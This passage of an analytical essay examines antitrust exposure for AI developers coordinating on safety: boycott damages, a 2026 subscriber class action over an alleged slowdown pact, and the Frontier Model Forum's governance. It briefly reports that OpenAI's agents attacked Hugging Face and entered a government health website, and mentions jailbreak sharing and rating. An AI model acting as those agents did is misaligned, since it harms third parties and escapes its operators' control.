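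If D's model were helping people attack hospitals, the fastest way to stop this might be for three cloud businesses to switch it off together. But American antitrust law has no general exception for emergencies, and the Banks–Schiff bill, which might have provided one, has not passed, so the companies would have to act separately or ask the government to act.

### What D could recover

Suppose D sues over the withheld services, wins, and proves a loss of $200 million. The judge triples this to $600 million and adds D's legal costs. The forum and each of the five other members are liable for the whole sum.

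If the five members split the $600 million equally, each would pay $120 million. But D can collect all of it from A, and *Texas Industries* bars A from recovering anything from the other members. Settlements can make this worse. If B, C, E and F each settle for $30 million, the judge subtracts their $120 million after trebling, which leaves $480 million for A and the forum. In practice A would pay nearly all of that, because a forum funded by membership fees is unlikely to have much money.

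The 2004 act on standards bodies could in theory limit the forum's liability to single damages, but it probably would not cover this case. The table shows how the limit would change the damages, excluding legal costs and interest.

| Who has the limit | The most the forum can owe | The most each member can owe | The most D can collect in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |
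| The forum only | $200 million | $600 million | $600 million |
| The forum and the members | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |

If the limit covers only the forum, D can still collect $600 million, and the members' exposure doesn't change. The limit might keep the forum from bankruptcy, but it does little to reassure a member's lawyers.

A member that votes against the boycott is not automatically safe, because it still joins the boycott if it then withholds services. Under a 1978 Supreme Court decision about gypsum-board makers, a company that wants to leave a conspiracy has to act against the conspiracy's aims and make this known to the others. F could write to the other members that it will keep supplying D, and then do so.

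D would also have to separate the loss the boycott caused from the loss D brought on itself. If $150 million of the $200 million loss came from customers who left after reading press reports about the unfinished tests, the boycott cost D only $50 million, and the trebled award falls to $150 million. A European court would award only the $50 million, plus interest.

A published finding is much less likely to lead to liability, but the risk still matters. If the members' lawyers think D has a 5% chance of winning $600 million, the expected judgment is $30 million, not counting the cost of several years of litigation.

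### The class action over slowing down

No developer has sued a forum over a finding, but customers have sued developers for allegedly agreeing to slow down. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the country, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

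Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and his competitors' public messages that day as acceptance. Musk shared the essay on X about an hour after it appeared, commenting "Dario is right", and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed agreement. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace the alleged coordination to July, when the leading developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

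The plaintiffs accept that safety may require slower development, but they think companies should be responsible for their own products and not restrain one another. They do not object to the developers asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and Noerr immunity would protect those requests.

*Professional Engineers* supports the plaintiffs' legal theory, but they will have more trouble with the facts.

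- **Agreement.** Praising a proposal is different from promising to carry it out. Amodei's remark that some coordination would need government support suggests that he thought it had not begun. The plaintiffs' best evidence is probably Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". But that work could consist of safety measures that OpenAI takes by itself.
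- **Restraint.** The plaintiffs need to show something that the companies held back because of the agreement. OpenAI had already paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Holland & Knight, and it had its own reasons to do so.
- **Loss.** The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared, so they can hardly have lost much by then. They could still ask for an injunction, which requires only a threatened loss.
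- **The class.** Someone who uses a chatbot to write birthday messages may lose nothing if the next model arrives late. The federal appeals court for the western states is fairly relaxed about this. According to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Fall 2025 Class Action Issues Update* (2025), it has said that uninjured members endanger a class only if their number is "great".

Despite these problems, the case could matter because of the size of the class. If a slowdown made a $20-a-month subscription worth 10% less for a year, each subscriber would lose $24, too little to sue over alone. Ten million subscribers would together lose $240 million, and trebled damages would be $720 million.

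SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Arbitration is a serious threat to a case like this if the contract also forbids class claims. The Supreme Court held in *Italian Colors* that such a ban is not invalid merely because arbitrating alone would cost more than the plaintiff could win. However, the American Antitrust Institute's *Class Action Issues Update Spring 2026* (2026) notes that plaintiffs can still challenge a clause that prevents them from effectively pursuing their legal remedies. In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The main question, whether the companies may lawfully agree to slow down, was still undecided on 19 November,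 according to Legal 500.

On 12 November, four non-profit groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the groups won, the companies would slow down under a court order, not by agreement with one another. A forum's published finding that a developer had skipped its safety tests would be useful evidence for such plaintiffs, which gives D another reason to fight the finding.

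### Why a finding about one company is different

In a joint slowdown, each company gives up some freedom to compete on condition that the others do the same. Holland & Knight lists limits that developers might agree to, including limits on the computing power they use in training and on the use of AI to improve AI. A finding about D, by contrast, concerns what D has already done and leaves A, B, C, E and F free to release whatever they like.

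The difference can disappear, because a finding that D released a model too early is also a finding that it should have waited. Whether it does depends on who sets the waiting time. D controls its own schedule if it can rewrite its framework next month and promise fewer tests, and the forum then only checks whether D told the truth. But if D needs the forum's approval to change its framework, the members control each other's release dates. They would then be using investigations to police the slowdown, which falls under the per se theory that Mayer Brown describes.

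Experts disagree about how well AI developers could defend a joint slowdown. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have left themselves little room for a defence by talking about slowing down. He says they could have proposed developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and is lawful as an ancillary restraint, meaning a limit reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. His argument fits joint work on safety procedures better than a bare agreement to slow down, which has no larger project to support.

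Competitors can also break the law by agreeing to be less careful. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for working together on emissions technology and agreeing not to do better than the law required. A forum that told its members they didn't need to go beyond the published frameworks could face a similar complaint, as could members who agreed to clear one another.

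### Designs that lower the risk

Independent judges would reduce the risk most, because D could no longer say that its competitors had condemned it. Amodei has proposed that developers give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, continuing access to their systems and staff. Holland & Knight notes that each developer can arrange this itself, without coordinating with competitors. An evaluator's independence may still be disputed. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, complains that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. A funding link does not prove bias, but D's lawyers would ask about it if METR ruled against D, so the forum should let D object to an evaluator before the inquiry starts.

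The evaluators should judge D only against its own framework. This keeps the members from agreeing on common release rules. To discourage companies from weakening their frameworks once checks begin, the evaluators could publish each new version next to the old one so that customers can see the changes.

The members should also avoid any joint follow-up, including discussing at the forum how to respond to the finding. Each cloud business can read the published report and decide alone how to respond, and it should record its reasons.

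The forum can refer a serious breach to the government. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties in court if they don't. Noerr immunity would protect a genuine complaint to the FTC or the attorney general, but perhaps not a press release about the complaint, so the forum should check a release's wording as carefully as a published finding's.

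## Does antitrust exposure explain why the Frontier Model Forum does not rule on its members?

Antitrust law has shaped what the Forum's members tell one another, but there is little public evidence that it explains why the Forum does not judge them. The founders did not give the Forum that job in 2023. The companies it would be judging fund it and fill its board, and it does not appear to judge them even in ways that carry almost no antitrust risk. This conclusion is tentative because the legal advice the founders received is not public.

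### What the founders set up

The Forum opened in July 2023 with four members and now has six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations. It has three mandates, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page:

1. identify best practices and support the development of standards
2. advance the science of AI safety and security
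3. help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information.

The Forum could do all of this without ever asking whether a member follows the practices it has identified.

The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, works under a board of members' representatives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one from each company: OpenAI's head of national security policy, Anthropic's head of global affairs, policy directors from Google DeepMind and Meta, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and a director from Amazon's cloud business.

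Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six companies paid equal shares in 2025, each contributed $500,000, and the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if it offended one of them into leaving.

The Frontier Model Forum's founders had planned some outside influence. Their early statement *Our purpose* promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to help guide the Forum's priorities. A 2024 version of its *Our mission* page still promised one, but the 2026 version does not mention a board.

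Companies that want to join the Frontier Model Forum have to pass something like a safety review. According to its *Membership* page, they must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of their models. They must also support outside evaluations, commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years, and show that their review processes can delay or suspend a release.

The page does not explain what happens if a member stops meeting these conditions, for example by withdrawing its safety framework a year after joining. The published terms do not set out who could complain, who would decide, or whether the company would have to leave. The annual report and the Forum's accounts of its information sharing do not describe such a procedure either, or explain why it is missing. The founders said in 2023 that they would write a charter, and many associations include an expulsion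 clause in theirs, so the Forum may have an unpublicised power to remove members.

Rejecting an applicant carries much the same antitrust risk as expelling a member. So if the Forum's lawyers accept a safety test for applicants, antitrust law can hardly be the only reason the Forum has no such test for members. But the Forum does not publish its decisions on applicants, so the test may be a formality.

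### The agreement that lawyers helped to write

The best evidence of legal caution at the Forum concerns information sharing. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to tell each other about three subjects:

- weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards
- threats from people who try to break into models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

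The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the Forum had spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and to establish "necessary legal protections". It does not mention antitrust, but the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says members had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks through a system that kept them confidential and ensured "antitrust compliance". The Forum also planned to include AI developers outside its membership.

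The Forum's lawyers evidently considered antitrust, and they found a lawful way for six competitors to exchange sensitive technical information. The Forum spent a year designing this narrow arrangement because its members wanted to share warnings. It has not announced a similar effort to find a lawful way to judge them. That may be because a verdict on a competitor is much harder to defend than a warning about an attack, or because nobody asked for one.

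According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, members may use information shared under the Forum's agreement for only nine purposes, such as detecting threats, testing their own systems for a flaw, or doing safety research. Checking whether another member has broken its promises is not one of them, so an investigating panel would have trouble using anything the accused company had shared that way.

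The brief also contains the closest thing the Forum has published to a reason for not judging its members. It warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and that legal ambiguity can make this worse. Antitrust law could contribute to both the liability and the ambiguity. But even without antitrust law, companies would still be afraid to give their rivals damaging information.

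The Forum was explaining how to design information sharing, though, not why it has no disciplinary procedure. It cited nuclear energy as an industry with useful lessons, and American nuclear operators both share information and grade each other's plants. An industry can therefore do both, at least when the grades stay confidential and the companies hardly compete.

In the brief, reports of serious incidents go to a government authority, not to the Forum. The Forum's next big project, proposed in November 2026, was a scale that rates jailbreak techniques, not the developers whose models they defeat. The scale, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, gives each technique zero to three points on four measures, including how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools.

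It is unclear whether the Frontier Model Forum commented on its members' security incidents in the summer of 2026. The updates on its *FMF Information Sharing* page end with the May brief, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the Forum may have responded elsewhere. The Australian government did criticize OpenAI after the company's agents got into a government health website, calling the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

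### What developers say about antitrust

Anthropic raised the problem before the arguments of 2026. In a 2024 submission to a US government agency, it asked regulators for guidance on "permissible AI industry safety coordination". Felstead (2025) quotes the submission in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* and adds that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies even if their fears are not well founded. A published finding would probably be lawful in the United States, but a company that wrongly believed otherwise would still avoid it.

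In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate safety discussions between developers or at least make them possible by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports both this proposal and Altman's answer that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

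Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and needed no waiver, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable. Business Today reports that Lehane said Anthropic had proposed one.

Both companies had an interest in the positions they took. A waiver could greatly benefit a leading developer, and some critics doubt that safety is the real motive. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". OpenAI was already in the talks, so if Lehane had said that the talks needed a waiver, he would have been admitting that his company was taking a legal risk. Anthropic's 2024 submission is better evidence of a genuine concern, because it predates any public dispute over a slowdown.

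None of these statements is about judging a member. Anthropic asked for guidance on coordination in general, and Amodei's essay, which called for protection for conversations, was about the pace of development. A company that fears the legal risk of a joint slowdown may not have thought much about the legal risk of a report that one member had skipped a test.

Later statements will be harder to interpret because anything these companies now say about antitrust could become evidence, so their lawyers will probably want them to say very little. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers' class action already relies on the exchange about the waiver.

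### The standards body they planned

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had meanwhile started work on a new organisation. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Amodei's essay. OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

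On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, no established news outlet appears to have reported a launch.

The companies took FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, as their model. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have. The fullest description comes from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, where 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarises The Information's report. The body would:

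- support testing by outsiders before a model's release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- settle how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors.

The planners had not decided whether the body should test models itself. A US government centre already does some of this work, but some planners thought it lacked the resources. They had discussed well-known outsiders as possible leaders, including former US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. The planners had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

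The rule about voluntary promises would bring the body closer to judging its members than the Forum has ever come, because the body could not decide how a company should carry out a promise without some idea of what would count as breaking it. But the body might still leave the judging to the auditors it accredits, which would carry less antitrust risk.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight, which fits the antitrust explanation, since such oversight shields FINRA from antitrust suits. Oversight would also have had other attractions, such as public trust and authority over developers that did not want to join. The plan fell through after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

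They then went ahead with a FINRA-style body that no agency would supervise. This created a new antitrust problem, because Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to join the first round of evaluations, and some in the industry worried that the standards would shut competitors out. Three leading developers that write the tests their rivals may later have to pass are arguably taking a bigger legal risk than a forum would by publishing one accurate finding.

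### Other possible reasons

Antitrust exposure is one of at least eight plausible reasons why the Forum does not rule on its members. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were the main reason.

| Possible reason | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Antitrust risk | The Forum avoids risky kinds of judgment but uses the safe ones, and its members ask for legal protection for findings |
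| No mandate | The Forum has no rules or staff for handling complaints, and its members have not tried to add any |
| Control by the members | The Forum avoids judgments that would embarrass a member, even if they are clearly lawful |
| Fear of retaliation | Members avoid criticising each other wherever the other company could respond in kind |
| Defamation risk | The Forum stays silent about named companies, with or without an antitrust exemption |
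| Promises that companies can rewrite | Members try to agree on what the promises mean before anyone judges whether they have kept them |
| Protecting information sharing | The Forum keeps judgment and sharing apart, and worries mainly about trust |
| Outside auditors and regulators | The Forum stays out because others judge its members, or because the founders expected them to |

The best-documented reason is that the Forum's stated purposes do not include judging anyone. This reason also explains the least, because the founders wrote those purposes and could have included judging members. The other reasons might explain why they left it out, or why they have not added it since.

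### What the Forum could have done safely

If antitrust risk were the main reason the Forum does not rule on its members, it should at least have used the kinds of judgment that carry the least risk. It could have asked outsiders to compare the members' published safety frameworks and list the promises in each, which would require no confidential information and no verdict from a competitor. It could also have published a yearly list of which members had updated their frameworks and what they had removed, or commissioned a confidential review of each member and given the result only to that member.

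The annual report mentions a series of technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, including one on third-party assessments, but describes no comparison or grading of the members themselves. The Forum might review members confidentially, but a public comparison would be known, and antitrust law does not easily explain the lack of one.

Control by the members is a better explanation than antitrust exposure. Six companies fund this small organisation and sit on its board, and they have no obvious reason to let it publish a ranking that puts one of them last. The Forum's website no longer mentions the promised advisory board, which also fits this explanation, though the reason may be innocent, such as difficulty finding people to serve.

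The Forum's small budget supports both explanations. With $3 million a year, it could hardly afford a lawsuit like the one that closed GARM. The small budget also makes it more dependent on each member's goodwill.

### Why the change in 2026 matters

Antitrust risk did not fall between 2023 and September 2026. The US agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, X sued the advertisers, and the FTC acted against advertising agencies over common standards. If antitrust had been the main obstacle, the three developers should have become more reluctant to set up a body with some say over how they keep their promises. Instead, they began planning one. The Information reported that the plan was taking shape six days after the subscribers had sued all three companies.

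The pressure on the members had changed because of the Hugging Face attack and their own leaders' warnings that development was moving too fast. That suggests they could have set up a stronger body earlier but did not want it enough.

A weakness of this argument is that planning an organisation is much easier than giving it power over its founders. The body may never launch, or its founders may remove anything that resembles a finding. 李 cites a person who had worked with the Forum and doubted that such organisations solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes set them up in response to public worry.

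### Explanations that are harder to test

Fear of retaliation is a plausible explanation in a group of six, because a company that judges another can expect to be judged in turn and may prefer to avoid that. But in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a pilot exercise, and OpenAI published its findings. The two companies had agreed to this in advance, and they were testing models, not checking whether the other had kept its promises. Still, the exercise shows that neither fear of retaliation nor antitrust law need stop developers from publishing results about a rival when both sides consent.

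The available facts are not enough to separate the effect of defamation risk on the Forum from that of antitrust risk. Either would make the Forum careful about what it says about named companies, and it could reduce both by being accurate and hearing the accused company first. The developers' public remarks on legal risk have been about antitrust, but this is weak evidence that they worry about it more, because the remarks concerned cooperation, which does not create defamation risk. One test would be whether the Forum began to rule on its members after a law exempted safety cooperation from antitrust, since defamation law would still apply.

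A finding is also less useful if the company can respond by rewriting its promise. The plan to settle how developers should carry out their promises suggests that the three companies saw vague promises as a problem. But vagueness does not explain the Forum's silence about clear promises, such as a commitment to finish a named test before release. Even if a company later rewrites that promise, an outsider can check whether the company had kept it when it released the model.

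Outside auditors and regulators cannot be the original reason the Forum does not rule on its members, because most of them arrived too late. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed an accord with the White House that commits each to internal controls and an outside auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and aim for a review by a board committee by 31 January 2027. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, each company chooses its own auditor, and the FTC might punish a company that broke its commitments.

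The Forum also predates the state laws. California's requirements took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow a year later. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. For its first two and a half years, the Forum therefore could not leave the work of judging its members to a state regulator or auditor of this kind.

The founders may nevertheless have expected governments, rather than the Forum, to rule on members' conduct. In 2023 they described the Forum as "one vehicle" for discussion and action on AI safety, and said it would support government initiatives. The May 2026 brief, under which incident reports go to governments, is consistent with that. The new auditors and laws also give the members a good reason not to add a disciplinary procedure now.

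### How much antitrust probably contributes

Antitrust risk was probably a supporting reason. The members' lawyers would have had a respectable objection to a disciplinary panel and a strong one to a joint penalty such as withholding cloud services, but there is no public sign that anyone made such a proposal. The members' control of the Forum explains more, because it also explains why the Forum does not make comparisons of its members that would be safe and lawful. The founders' expectation that governments would supervise developers may have made the decision easier.

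New evidence could strengthen or weaken the antitrust explanation. Documents from 2023 might show that a founder wanted the Forum to check members' promises and dropped the idea on legal advice. Such advice is usually privileged, so the customers' lawsuit may never reveal it. The rules of the planned Standards Authority would be easier to obtain. If the Authority opens with power to rule on its founders' promises and Congress has not passed an exemption, antitrust will look like a poor explanation for why the Forum does not rule on its members. If the founders remove that power on antitrust advice but keep the rest of the plan, the explanation will look much stronger than it does now.
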